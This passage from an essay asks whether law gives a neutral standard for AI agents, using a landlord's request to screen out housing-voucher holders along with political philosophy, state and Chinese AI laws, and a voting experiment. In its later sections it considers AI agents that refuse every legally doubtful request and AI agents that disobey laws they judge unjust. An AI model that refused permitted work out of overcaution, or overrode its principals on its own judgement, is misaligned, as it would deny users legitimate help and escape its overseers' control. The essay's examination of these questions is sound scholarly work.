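Two of these ideas apply to disputes about AI with little change. A rule has neutrality of justification if the reasons people give for it do not assume that one side's values are the right ones. It has neutrality of effect if it leaves the competing sides equally well placed.

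The argument from neutral ground also relies on an idea that Patten does not list, *neutrality of origin*. A rule has it if nobody made or chose the rule with the present dispute in mind. This is close to neutrality of aim, but a rule can have either without the other, so a rule that is neutral in origin can still be severely biased. Suppose a parliament banned a religious minority's books in 1650. Its aim was partisan, but it did not have AI in mind, so the ban is neutral in origin in a dispute over whether an AI should quote those books.

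Patten finds faults in the other tests too. Neutrality of justification would allow a government to establish a church for the sake of social stability. The government might not believe the church's doctrines, but expect citizens to respect the state more if it had an official church. Most people would call this favouritism. Neutrality of effects is too demanding, since almost no policy achieves it. Even basic liberties fail this test, because unpopular ways of life find it harder to survive when people are free to leave them.

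Other philosophers reject the ideal of neutrality itself. Patten cites George Sher, who thinks governments have as much right as private individuals to promote what is good. If Sher is right, a state can justify a voucher statute without being neutral, but the statute's supporters can't then call it neutral ground. Thomas Nagel instead argued that the supposedly neutral standpoint from which John Rawls derived his principles of justice already assumed a liberal and individualistic view of life.

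Patten replies that people can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. An AI developer might follow the law only to avoid lawsuits, and its selfish motive would not make the law less neutral. But a tenant or a landlord doesn't share that motive, so they would each need another reason to accept the law as a standard.

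### Testing a voucher statute

Suppose a state passed a statute in 1995 that forbids landlords to reject voucher holders. No legislator was thinking about AI agents, so the statute has neutrality of origin in a dispute between an AI developer and its critics. But the legislators passed it to settle a dispute between landlords and tenants. When a landlord asks an agent to screen out voucher holders, the dispute about AI is largely that same housing dispute. The landlord can fairly say that the legislature ruled against him and that the agent is only applying that ruling.

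Whether the statute has neutrality of justification depends on the reasons for it. A legislator who voted for it because turning away poor tenants is unjust assumed that the tenants' view of fairness was right. Another might have voted for it because vouchers that nobody can use waste public money, a reason a landlord could accept without changing his mind about fairness. Legislators often support the same text for different reasons, so it may be impossible to identify the legislature's reason. The test is easier to pass as Patten describes it, because a policy qualifies if suitable reasons *could* support it. A clever defender could probably find such reasons for most housing laws.

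The statute fails the test of effect because it gives tenants access to more homes and takes a choice away from landlords. The state could offset the loss, for instance by paying for any damage that voucher holders cause, but the two sides would have to agree on how much the lost choice was worth. A state that allows the screening also fails the test, because it leaves landlords with the choice and voucher holders with fewer homes. Each side will also prefer a different baseline. A landlord will compare the statute with a market in which he can choose his tenants freely, and a tenant with one in which landlords treat her money the same as anyone else's.

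Liberals also may not want neutrality here at all. Patten's state is neutral between ways of life, but it starts from values that are not meant to be neutral, such as a fair opportunity for people to live by their own beliefs. He thinks the state need not be neutral toward views that would deny others that opportunity. Landlords and tenants disagree about what is fair, which is closer to a disagreement about those starting values than to one about religion or sport, so a state that is neutral in Patten's sense may still have to take a side.

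### Equal treatment as an alternative

Patten himself proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which requires the state to be equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good, whatever its motives or the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Softball players benefit more than cricketers because there are too few cricketers to make up a game. Patten still considers the policy neutral because both groups have the same right to use the field. Taxing the goods one group uses at 15% and the goods another group uses at 25% would not be neutral, even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

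An objector can ask which groups should be compared. The field policy treats softball and cricket alike, but it does nothing for people who would rather grow vegetables there. A statute that forbids landlords from considering any lawful source of income treats all tenants alike, but a landlord will object that it treats him differently from a tenant. Equal treatment is easiest to judge when people agree on which groups or activities are comparable.

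Some complaints about AI concern unequal treatment. Gemini's refusal to depict white couples was unequal treatment regardless of Google's motives, and anyone could detect it by changing one word in a request. But a developer can correct this without using law, by adopting equal treatment as one of its own values and publishing the results of such tests. If users mean equal treatment when they ask for neutrality, a company's rules can be neutral too.

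### Laws written for AI

The general laws of fraud, theft and contract fit the claim that nobody chose law for AI, but recent statutes about AI do not.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors, and SB 813 provides for a state agency to designate some organisations as expert verifiers. The legislators were concerned with AI companies. In *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, CBS News quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

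OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Gizmodo described the bills as approved by the AI industry and also cited a statement by Anthropic. The evidence about Anthropic's position is weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the official analysis for a July hearing, lists neither company among the bill's registered supporters, but quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties.

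The industry was also divided. The trade association TechNet opposed SB 813 because it would add to a patchwork of state rules, and Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance objected to both bills on similar grounds.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the drafts of the bill, which show how much the parties had at stake. An early version would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The legislature later dropped this protection. The version before the committee in July created a standards commission with two seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI. The final law has no commission, but it requires the state agency to set up working groups that collect the views of interested parties.

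These laws contain little about how an AI system should behave. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that they don't require developers to have an audit, though one may help them limit their liability for harm. The laws matter to the argument mainly because an audit under either one examines whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. If governments used such audits to check whether AI agents were obeying the law, the parties to the dispute would have helped decide who does the checking.

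The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, bears more directly on what AI systems may produce. Legislators made it for AI, so its origin is not neutral in disputes about such images. Even so, few users seem likely to object to it, because few think anyone should be making these images. If people objected to rules mainly because they were made for AI, this ban should be among the most disputed. Its likely acceptance gives some reason to think that people can accept a rule for its content even if its makers had AI in mind.

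A statute written for AI can also borrow older legal categories. Kolt and colleagues point out that California's frontier AI act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Legislators decided to apply these existing categories to AI. A developer could accuse them of singling out AI, but could hardly accuse them of defining theft to favour one side.

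### Who selects the laws

Even if legislators wrote every rule before AI existed, someone must still decide which rules an AI system follows. Kolt and colleagues list this among the design decisions that legal alignment requires. Their options include private law, such as agency, tort and property, and public law, such as criminal, constitutional and international law. If a developer can include or leave out each of these six areas, it can choose among 64 combinations, although some would be hard to defend. Someone must also choose a territory, a method of interpretation and a required level of confidence that the system is complying.

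The choice of which laws an agent follows can by itself decide a dispute. A developer could train its agent to obey criminal law but not housing law. The agent would then screen out applicants with housing vouchers even in a state that forbids it, much as it would if the developer had written "landlords may choose their tenants" into the agent's values. The developer would have imposed its own preference while truthfully claiming that every rule its agent followed came from a legislature.

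Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system could, by default, follow the laws that would apply to it if it were a human doing the same job. This would remove much of the developer's freedom, because the developer would no longer choose between areas of law. Outsiders could also more easily notice if the developer left something out.

Developers would still have to decide how to interpret the law and how strictly to apply it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and they acknowledge that following the law requires explicit design decisions about "legal interpretation and values". They also warn that automatic compliance could give force to rules that officials rarely enforce, even if legislators never intended such strict application. Suppose a state has investigated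 only a handful of complaints under its voucher statute. An agent that refused every unlawful screening request would apply the statute far more strictly than landlords are used to, and the developer, not the legislature, would have chosen that strictness.

Under this default, the developer has much less power than one that writes its own values. It cannot create a prohibition that no legislature has passed, and others can compare its reading of a statute with a court's. But it still has choices, and they matter most in the doubtful cases where users are most likely to complain.

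If a government makes these choices instead, a party to the dispute is still making them. Some supporters of law-following AI want legislatures to require it for certain agents. A legislature that did so would be choosing law as the standard for AI while aware of the present dispute. Later legislatures would also know that any new housing or speech law would govern AI agents as well as people, and companies would lobby accordingly. Older laws would still have been written without AI agents in mind, but the claim that nobody chose law for AI would become less true as more legislatures adopted the requirement.

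### A foreign code and a lottery

Suppose law is a good standard because nobody chose it for AI. Then another country's law could be a better standard than the parties' own. American developers, users and officials could agree that AI systems in the United States will follow the law of Uruguay. Uruguayan legislators weren't thinking about American AI disputes, and neither American landlords nor American tenants lobbied them. If the parties chose the country themselves, each would look for one whose laws it liked, but they could avoid that by picking one at random.

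They could also draw each rule by lot. For example, the rule on one slip could be that agents must refuse to screen out voucher holders, and the rule on the other that they must help do so. Before the draw, both sides would have an equal chance of getting the rule they want, and people could defend the method without saying that either side's values were right. A lottery is therefore more neutral than the 1995 statute in origin and justification, and arguably in effect too, at least until the draw.

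Few people would accept either arrangement for anything important, though this is a guess, since no experiment has offered either one to the parties. Americans would likely object that they have no vote in Uruguay, so they could not change a rule that turned out badly, and that Uruguayan law may not cover American housing vouchers. The losers of a lottery would likely object that they were given no reason for the result except that they had lost.

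The foreign code could fail just because its contents are unsuitable. To rule that out, imagine that Uruguay happens to have a statute identical to the American one. On the day the parties adopted it, the agent would behave exactly as it would under the American statute. Many Americans would presumably still prefer their own statute, since their representatives could amend it and their courts would interpret it. Now imagine instead that their state had passed its statute last year, after a long debate about AI agents. It would no longer be neutral in origin, but most residents would still regard it as binding. These cases suggest that neutrality of origin is neither sufficient nor necessary for people to accept a rule.

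People do accept lotteries in some circumstances. A coin toss decides who kicks off a football match, because both teams have an equal claim and need an answer. The spinner experiment showed that even a random device can guide people who mainly want to avoid a clash. A lottery is much less attractive to someone who thinks one of the options is unjust.

### When a group votes for its own rule

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether a rule works better if the people under it have voted for it. They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each round, each player was paired with another member of their group and chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 60 and left the other with 10, so defecting always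 earned a player more. Over ten rounds, cooperation fell from 32% to 7%.

The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. The computer decided at random whether to count the votes and, if it did not, whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether they would face the fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided, and then played ten more rounds.

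The fine turned the game into one of coordination, in which cooperating was still risky. Cooperating earned 2 points more than defecting if the partner cooperated but 30 points less if the partner defected. A player who cared only about points would therefore cooperate only if the chance of the partner doing so was above 30/32, or about 94%.

Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people, so comparing them with other groups would be misleading. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared individuals who had voted the same way. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round after the vote.

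| | Voted for the fine | Voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, decided by vote | 82% | 41% |
| Fine, decided by computer | 58% | 42% |
| No fine, decided by vote | 24% | 15% |
| No fine, decided by computer | 24% | 4% |

Among players who had voted for the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when the group's vote imposed it than when the computer did. Among those who had voted against it, the source of the fine made no difference in that round. Some of them cooperated more in later rounds if the fine had come from a vote, but Dal Bó and colleagues think this was partly because they had met more cooperative partners.

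Players who won the vote might have cooperated more only because the result showed them that others in the group wanted to cooperate. To test this, the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students and told them whether at least two or at most two members had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, players who had voted for it and knew that at least two members of their group had done so cooperated 62.5% of the time, still well below 82%. The researchers estimate that knowing how others voted explained only about a fifth of the original gap.

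A computer imposed the fine at random, so its origin was completely neutral, but it worked less well among its supporters than the same fine did when the group had chosen it. This is a problem for anyone who praises law on the grounds that nobody chose it. The random fine still raised cooperation from 24% to 58% among those who had voted for it, and from 4% to 42% among those who had voted against it. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the total effect of a voted fine to the fine itself and about a quarter to the fact that the group had chosen it.

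If the result extends to legislation, it favours recent statutes written for AI, which fit the neutral-ground argument worst. A statute written for AI this year is less neutral in origin than the statute of 1995, but the people it governs had a more recent say in who wrote it. Hardly any of today's young landlords or tenants could vote when the legislature passed the 1995 statute. Voters still have some say over old law, because they can elect a legislature to repeal it and may have chosen not to. The experiment did not test whether the power to repeal a rule has the same effect as a vote to adopt it.

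The result may not generalize. Each student had one of four votes on the rule itself, whereas a citizen has one vote among millions for a representative who will vote on hundreds of bills. Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings may be most useful for small settings such as villages, firms and academic departments. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect in the same data with a different method but did not find it in an experiment where people did paid work and their earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. The benefit of voting may therefore depend on whether people need to coordinate.

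Acceptance is most in doubt among people who dislike the rule, and among them the vote made no difference at first. A landlord who opposed the voucher statute is more like a student who voted against the fine. An AI agent complicates the comparison further. The students decided for themselves whether to cooperate, but a law-following agent will refuse to screen tenants whether or not its user respects the statute. The user's attitude affects whether he accepts the refusal or looks for another agent.

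The experiment also did not compare law with company values. A developer has a large stake in what its models may do, unlike the computer, which had nothing to gain or lose from whether the players faced a fine. Given that difference, a defender of law can argue that no single party controls it, which is a weaker claim than that nobody chose it for AI. SB 813 fits the weaker claim better, since OpenAI supported the bill, TechNet opposed it, and its early promise of legal protection for developers was later dropped. A company's own rules don't meet even this weaker standard, because the company can rewrite them without anyone else's consent.

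## The political choices already written into law

Even if no single party controls the law, one side usually wins when a legislature votes. Some states protect voucher holders because the tenants' supporters had enough votes, while in others they lost or never forced a vote. A law-following agent applies the result whenever a landlord makes a request. Critics can therefore object that law is mainly a record of who won earlier political fights.

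### The votes on vouchers

In December 2014 the city council of Austin, Texas, forbade landlords to reject tenants because they would pay with a housing voucher. The local apartment association sued. In 2015 the state legislature stopped Texas cities and counties from making such rules, except to protect military veterans. California's legislature, by contrast, voted in 2019 to extend an existing ban on discrimination by source of income to cover vouchers.

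The rule in Austin could change without anyone in Texas changing their mind about what is fair. Landlords lost in the city, but a different set of voters had elected the state majority, which sided with them. Under the city's ordinance, a law-following agent would have had to refuse if a landlord asked it to screen out voucher holders. After the state overrode the ordinance, the agent would have had no legal reason to refuse.

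Some supporters of law as a guide for AI describe it as a record of shared values. In *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, Johnston (2023) treats democratically made law as essentially the same as "consensus ethics" and says that both should reflect the agreement of a significant majority of those affected. This may be true of the law of murder, but it describes Texas housing law poorly, since two elected bodies reached opposite conclusions within a year and a bare majority would have been enough in either.

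### The rules behind a free market

Boeglin cites the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy for the complaint that law reinforces an unequal distribution of wealth and power and makes it look legitimate. Kennedy is a leading figure in critical legal studies, a movement which holds that legal reasoning cannot be separated from politics. His *The Role of Law in Economic Thought* (1985) examines nineteenth-century American economists who described market outcomes as natural, free, just and best for everyone. One of them wrote that labourers were in every way the economic equals of capitalists.

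According to Kennedy, lawyers of the period made this picture more believable by claiming that all of private law followed logically from two rights, the right to have others respect one's property and the right to have one's agreements enforced. If so, the state used force only to protect what people had earned and enforce what they had promised. Law seemed to add nothing of its own to how the market distributed income.

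Kennedy replies that nobody can deduce a single set of rules from those two rights. Many systems of property and contract are possible, and people can defend each in the name of freedom or justice. But each distributes income differently, so nobody can judge whether "property and contract" are fair without knowing which property and contract rules are meant. Kennedy credits the idea to Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer who published it in 1923, and returned to Hale's work in *The Stakes of Law, or Hale and Foucault!* (1991).

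The same reasoning applies to a state with no voucher statute. A landlord there relies on the law when he turns away a voucher holder, because property law allows him to exclude people and the police will remove anyone who moves in without his permission. That state has also chosen a rule about vouchers. An agent that helps him screen out voucher holders applies a political choice just as much as an agent that refuses to do so in California.

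This also exposes a bias in neutrality of origin, the idea that a rule is neutral if nobody made it with the present dispute in mind. It favours the oldest rules, which people have often stopped seeing as choices. Kennedy describes how lawyers turned supposedly natural rules of property and contract into constitutional limits, then argued that legislatures had no power to change them.

Kennedy's broader claim, that this body of thought served to legitimate oppression, is less well supported. He calls his account of the economists a series of "dogmatic general statements" and says he will not try to prove the claim. He also draws his evidence from textbooks and legal theory, which are a poor guide to how legislatures vote. The point about distribution doesn't depend on his broader claim, and it doesn't imply that the rich always win, since voucher statutes are victories for people with low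 incomes.

### Does enactment make a law legitimate?

Nay concedes that law partly reflects past political power, but defends it as a source of society's values because the alternatives lack an authoritative way to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Those alternatives are opinion surveys, people paid to label situations as ethical or unethical, and developers' own beliefs.

This defence works only if democratic enactment gives a law legitimacy, and some critics of Nay's proposal deny that a government makes a law legitimate just by imposing it. They point out that unjust power can distort the institutions that are supposed to test and correct the law, as when a state stops some of its people from voting. They also note that AI developers have to work with existing law, which may be very different from the law an ideal democracy would pass.

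A Chinese law illustrates this objection. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures for services that use AI to generate text, images and other content for the public. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", a list promoted by the Communist Party that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. It forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or damages the country's image. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, sex, age and other traits.

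These measures are ordinary enacted law. Public bodies made them, anyone can read them, and they bind everyone who offers such a service in China. A defender of the neutral-ground argument might reject them because they were written for AI, but older Chinese law, written without AI in mind, raises the same problem. China's criminal code has banned inciting subversion of state power since 1997. In 2009 a Beijing court used that ban to sentence the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison, partly for his role in a manifesto calling for constitutional democracy. A law-following agent in China would have reason to refuse to help draft a similar manifesto today.

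### Accepting a law while rejecting its content

The best reply to all this starts by admitting that laws favour some political views over others, so their authority has to rest on how they were made. Boeglin quotes the legal ethicists Alice Woolley and Bradley Wendel, who argue that law can have moral force because of its status in a democratic state, not because its content is good. A landlord could then think the voucher statute unfair and still have a reason to follow it. Several philosophers and legal scholars have tried to explain that reason.

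Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. They would have no reason to vote if they already agreed or could each go their own way. The voucher dispute has both features, because a landlord and an applicant can't each apply their own rule to the same flat. Waldron thinks a majority vote is a respectful way to choose the rule because it counts everyone's opinion equally, including those of people who end up in the minority.

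Waldron's account helps explain why a lottery seems a poor way to choose between two rules, since the result doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. His account also gives a reason against relying on company values, because users have no vote on a developer's rules.

Joseph Raz gives a different reason in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that an authority is normally justified if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Its directives should then replace some of those reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

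Suppose a landlord faces 100 decisions, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The law gives the right answer in 90 of them, the landlord's own judgement is right in 80, and the law's mistakes are unrelated to the landlord's.

| | Landlord right | Landlord wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Law right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Law wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The landlord disagrees with the law in 26 cases, and the law is right in 18 of them. If he overrides it whenever he disagrees, he makes 20 mistakes instead of 10. He does better by following the law even when he feels sure it is wrong, unless he can pick out the eight disagreements in which he is right. If the law were right in only 60 cases, he would do better to trust himself.

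Raz concludes that the law has authority over only some people on some questions, and he denies that people have a general duty to obey it. His test is most useful where experts know more than the public, as with drug safety, or where people mainly need to coordinate. It is much less useful for housing vouchers, because landlords and tenants disagree about which answers are mistakes. The test also has the awkward implication that an AI agent whose judgement became more reliable than the law's would have less reason to defer to the law on questions where only accuracy mattered.

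### Settlement for its own sake

In *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argue that a central moral function of law is to settle what people ought to do. This *settlement* gives people who still disagree one rule to act on, and a reason to follow it that doesn't depend on whether the rule is correct. They mention a driver who obeys a limit of 55 miles an hour while loudly condemning any limit below 70. She keeps her opinion and her right to campaign for it, and other drivers know what to expect of her.

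The settlement need not be permanent. A legislature can replace a statute, while a constitution is meant to last longer because it is harder to amend. Alexander and Schauer observe that Americans could argue about whether to have an official church or how many terms a president may serve, but the constitution has taken these questions off the political agenda, even for people who dislike the answers. *Alexander’s Constitutionalism*, which partly defends this theory, lists coordination, cooperation, stability and predictability as the benefits of legal settlement. In a related 2009 passage about robots, quoted by Johnston, the economist Robin Hanson thought that sharing a mutually acceptable law would matter more in the long run than agreeing on the right values.

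Even if a developer's own rules could settle matters too, they would lack public acceptance. Alexander and Schauer illustrate the problem with a joke. They imagine writing a new constitution that names the two of them as its supreme interpreters and takes effect once they have signed it and announced the signing in a law journal. They then sign it and announce it in the article. Their constitution meets its own conditions for validity, but it is not the constitution of the United States because Americans do not accept it as such. A company can likewise call a document its model's constitution and follow it faithfully without giving users any reason to accept it.

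The joke also applies to law. If authority depends on acceptance, a statute cannot guarantee its own authority any more than a company document can. Most Americans already accept that legislatures may pass housing laws, so the defender of law starts from a stronger position. But that advantage depends on public opinion, which could change.

Supporters of law also disagree about whose decision should be final. Alexander and Schauer want all other officials to treat the Supreme Court's reading of the constitution as binding, even when those officials think it is mistaken. Waldron opposes letting unelected judges overrule a legislature on questions of rights. An agent's designers would have to take a position on this whenever a court and a legislature disagreed.

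A defender who makes any of these replies concedes that the law is not neutral in its effects. The landlord who lost the vote is worse off. The defender can tell him that the parties needed one rule, that his vote counted as much as anyone else's, and that he may campaign for repeal. These points defend the procedure as fair and give him a reason to comply, but they don't make the statute neutral between him and his tenants.

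People can dispute procedures too. Austin's council and the Texas legislature were both elected, so being elected gives neither a stronger claim. The legislature prevailed because Texas law ranks it above the city, and a tenant in Austin might think that ranking unfair.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people can accept common rules with less conflict through an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which they agree on what to do in a particular case but give incompatible reasons for it. Legislators who support a voucher statute for different reasons can all vote for it without settling their argument about justice. Judges can do the same by comparing each new case with earlier ones. Sunstein thinks this protects people with unusual views, because a court that announces a grand principle may leave no room for them.

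In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Nicholas Caputo applies this idea to AI. He criticises an experiment in which Anthropic asked members of the public to vote on principles for a model. The majority's choices went into the model even though substantial minorities had rejected them. Agreement on a phrase such as "good for humanity" also doesn't show what people want the model to do, so the model has to interpret the phrase itself.

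Caputo suggests adding cases to the principles people choose. A language model would generate examples of how a principle might apply, and the person who chose it would mark the ones that fit what they meant. Researchers could then look for people who chose different principles but decided similar cases the same way. The model could learn from those decisions without anyone having to pick one principle over the others.

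Caputo presents this as a sketch that still needs testing. He worries that a language model may produce mostly typical examples and miss the unusual ones on which people would disagree. He also expects difficulty where the dispute really is about values. Vouchers are one example. A landlord and a tenants' union disagree about whether the agent should screen out a particular applicant, so there is no shared decision to learn from, and the outcome must still favour one of them.

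His proposal also uses the methods of law without its source of authority. The cases would come from volunteers and a language model, not from courts applying statutes. A developer could use the method to improve its own values, and if it worked, people might accept the results because they agreed with the decisions, not because anything had been enacted.

### Where the procedure is weak

Arguments from fair procedure lose their force where the procedure is unfair. China's measures do settle what the government requires of developers, which brings some of the benefits of predictability. But Waldron's reason does not apply, because a Chinese user who rejects the core socialist values cannot vote out the people who imposed them, and campaigning against them may be a crime. For that user, the measures resemble company values, except that switching to another provider in China would not help.

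Democracies also deny some people a vote. A permanent resident of the United States can hold a housing voucher but generally cannot vote for the state legislature that decides whether landlords must accept it. Children cannot vote either, and some states bar people with serious criminal convictions from voting. A defender of the voucher law therefore cannot claim that every tenant had a say in it. These exclusions do not make every statute illegitimate, and a company gives the same people no vote either.

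The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 is a much harder case. It ordered citizens to help federal officers capture people who had escaped from slavery, and punished anyone who hid them. It passed both houses of Congress, which O'Keefe and colleagues count in favour of federal statutes. Yet each of the replies gives a reason to deny it full authority. Waldron's argument fails here because the vote did not count the opinions of the people the Act harmed most. The Act fails Raz's test because nobody would act better by deferring to it. It also did badly as a settlement, because many people in the northern states refused to accept it and the country was at war eleven years later.

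But reaching these conclusions means looking at how a law was made or what it requires, which an agent that simply follows the law never does. Its developer or a government would have to tell it which laws deserve to be followed, and their answer would come from outside the law.

A developer that treats the law as a minimum can still have its agent refuse to help with persecution that an unjust law merely permits. But when a statute commands such a wrong, as the Fugitive Slave Act did, the agent must take part to meet even that minimum. The developer's only lawful choices may then be to try to change the law or to stop offering the service.

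### Reform for everyone

Boeglin responds to critics such as Kennedy that even if they are right about the law's flaws, the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, not only for AI. He sees no reason why those flaws should lead people to give AI different rules from their own.

This answer works well for vouchers. If the statute is unfair to landlords, it is unfair whether a person or an agent screens the applicants. A developer that exempted its agents would be overruling the legislature. Legal reform would also have wider effects once AI followed the law, so Nay expects political work to improve the law to become more meaningful. But losing a vote would also have worse consequences for the losers, since they would face agents that applied the result every time.

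An agent trained never to break the law is under different rules from people. Governments mostly leave people able to break the law and punish them afterwards. Lawbreaking has sometimes helped improve laws, particularly for people who could not vote.

In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Claudette Colvin, a fifteen-year-old Black schoolgirl, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She was too young to vote, and the state kept most Black adults from voting too. She became one of the plaintiffs in a lawsuit that led the federal courts to strike down bus segregation there in 1956. Black residents also boycotted the buses for months, and Alabama convicted Martin Luther King under a 1921 statute against boycotts. A law-following agent asked to organise car pools for the boycott might have refused.

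The agent might have found a legal reason to help in the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. A bold interpreter could have concluded that the rules segregating buses were also invalid. A cautious one would have followed those rules until a court struck them down, but legal change in such cases depends on someone taking the bold view while it is still risky.

Cautious AI agents could also slow ordinary legal development. Caputo uses the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but officials have to decide about bicycles, and each decision makes the next one easier to predict. As *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* notes, US federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so they need a real dispute before they can clarify a law. If agents refused every request that might be illegal, fewer people would take legally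 doubtful actions and fewer disputes would reach a judge. The most cautious reading of a statute could then become the rule in practice, even though no court had adopted it.

### Should an AI ever disobey?

None of this shows that AI agents should break laws they consider unjust. Disobedience has served bad causes as well as good ones. Alexander and Schauer point out that Abraham Lincoln refused to treat the Supreme Court's Dred Scott decision of 1857, which denied citizenship to Black Americans, as binding on everyone, and that resistance to school desegregation in Arkansas a century later rested on much the same view of the Court's authority. Caputo notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) that precedent requires judges to follow some decisions they disagree with. An agent that could override the law would need a way to tell Lincoln's cause from the segregationists', and its developer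 would have to supply it, which would revive the complaint that company values decide what AI does.

An AI agent's disobedience would also differ from a person's. Colvin risked jail, which was evidence that she was sincere and made others think about the rule she had broken. An AI agent faces no comparable risk. One person's disobedience also leaves everyone else to decide for themselves, but a developer that trained a popular model to ignore a statute could cause millions of violations with a single decision.

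An agent that refuses to break the law can still help people change it. It can draft a bill, find a lawyer, organise a lawful protest or explain how to challenge a statute in court without first violating it. The user also remains free to break the law without the agent's help, but that freedom will shrink in practice as people rely on agents for more of their work. The loss may be greatest inside government, where officials given a cruel but lawful order have sometimes delayed, resigned or told the press. An agent that took over their work would carry out such an order. It would refuse an illegal one, which is the main reason O'Keefe and colleagues want such agents in government.

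O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for the duty is strongest for the core of criminal and constitutional law. Limiting the duty to that core would leave more room for disobedience elsewhere. An agent might then help with a protest that broke a minor ordinance but still refuse to help with violence. But someone would have to decide which laws belong to the core, and Alabama used arrests to enforce the statute that Colvin challenged.

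## Which country's or state's law

Someone who trusts a legislature to decide how AI agents treat housing voucher holders must still say which legislature. A law has to stand out from the alternatives to serve as a focal point, but the landlord, the flat and the developer of the landlord's AI agent may each be in a state with a different law.

Suppose two parties agree to follow "the law" but face three equally prominent state laws and cannot consult each other. If each picks at random, they choose the same law a third of the time. They do better if some of the laws agree. If two forbid an act and one allows it, the parties follow the same rule with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9, which is only slightly better than if each had tossed a coin to decide whether the act was allowed.

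The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues says that one advantage of law is that it comes from "a small set of well-specified authoritative sources". This is a fair description of a single legal system, but the United States has federal law, fifty bodies of state law and thousands of local codes, and a developer with customers abroad must also consider the laws of other countries.

American eviction law differs considerably from state to state. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) contains 6,853 yes-or-no questions on state housing law, based on a database that legally trained researchers compiled by hand. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sorts them into 226 legal provisions, such as whether a corporate landlord needs a lawyer in court. The data cover 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as of January 2021.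 The answer varies by jurisdiction for 183 of the 226 provisions.

### A Texan landlord with a flat in New York

No federal statute settles nationwide whether landlords may refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Fair Housing Act does not prohibit discrimination based on source of income, so the states decide for themselves.

Section 250.007 of the Texas Local Government Code, which overrode Austin's ordinance, restricts cities and counties, not landlords. Texas has no statewide law that bans ordinary private landlords from turning voucher holders away, so most of them may do so.

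Since 2019, section 296 of New York's Executive Law has barred landlords from refusing a tenant because of a lawful source of income, which includes housing vouchers. The ban does not apply to a two-family house if the owner lives in one of the homes. In 2023 a trial judge in Tompkins County held that the state could not enforce the ban for federal vouchers, because landlords in the voucher programme must accept warrantless searches. The state appealed, so an agent applying New York law has to know the status of that case as well as the text of the statute.

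California's ban, in section 12955 of its Government Code, has covered vouchers since January 2020. The state has since begun requiring landlords who check credit history to let applicants with a rent subsidy offer other proof that they can pay their own share.

Suppose a landlord in Houston asks an agent to screen out voucher holders who apply for a flat in Buffalo, New York, that he owns but does not live in. The agent's developer is in San Francisco, and the agent runs on a server in Virginia. Virginia also bans landlords from rejecting applicants for using vouchers, but it exempts owners with no more than four rental homes in the state, and this landlord has none there.

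| Law the agent follows | Reason for choosing it | May it screen out voucher holders? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The user is there | Yes |
| New York | The flat is there | No, under the statute as written |
| California | The developer is there | No, if the agent treats the flat as Californian |
| Virginia | The server is there | Yes, because of the exemption for small owners |

California's housing law regulates homes in California, and a court would not normally apply it to a flat in Buffalo. An agent that refused on the basis of that law would be extending it beyond the homes California's legislature enacted it to regulate.

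The landlord must obey New York law when he lets a flat in Buffalo, whatever law the agent follows. An agent that followed Texas law would help him break the law that binds him, which a law-following agent is supposed to avoid. This is a strong reason to choose the law of the place where the flat is, but many requests to AI systems have no such obvious location.

### Who gains from each way of choosing

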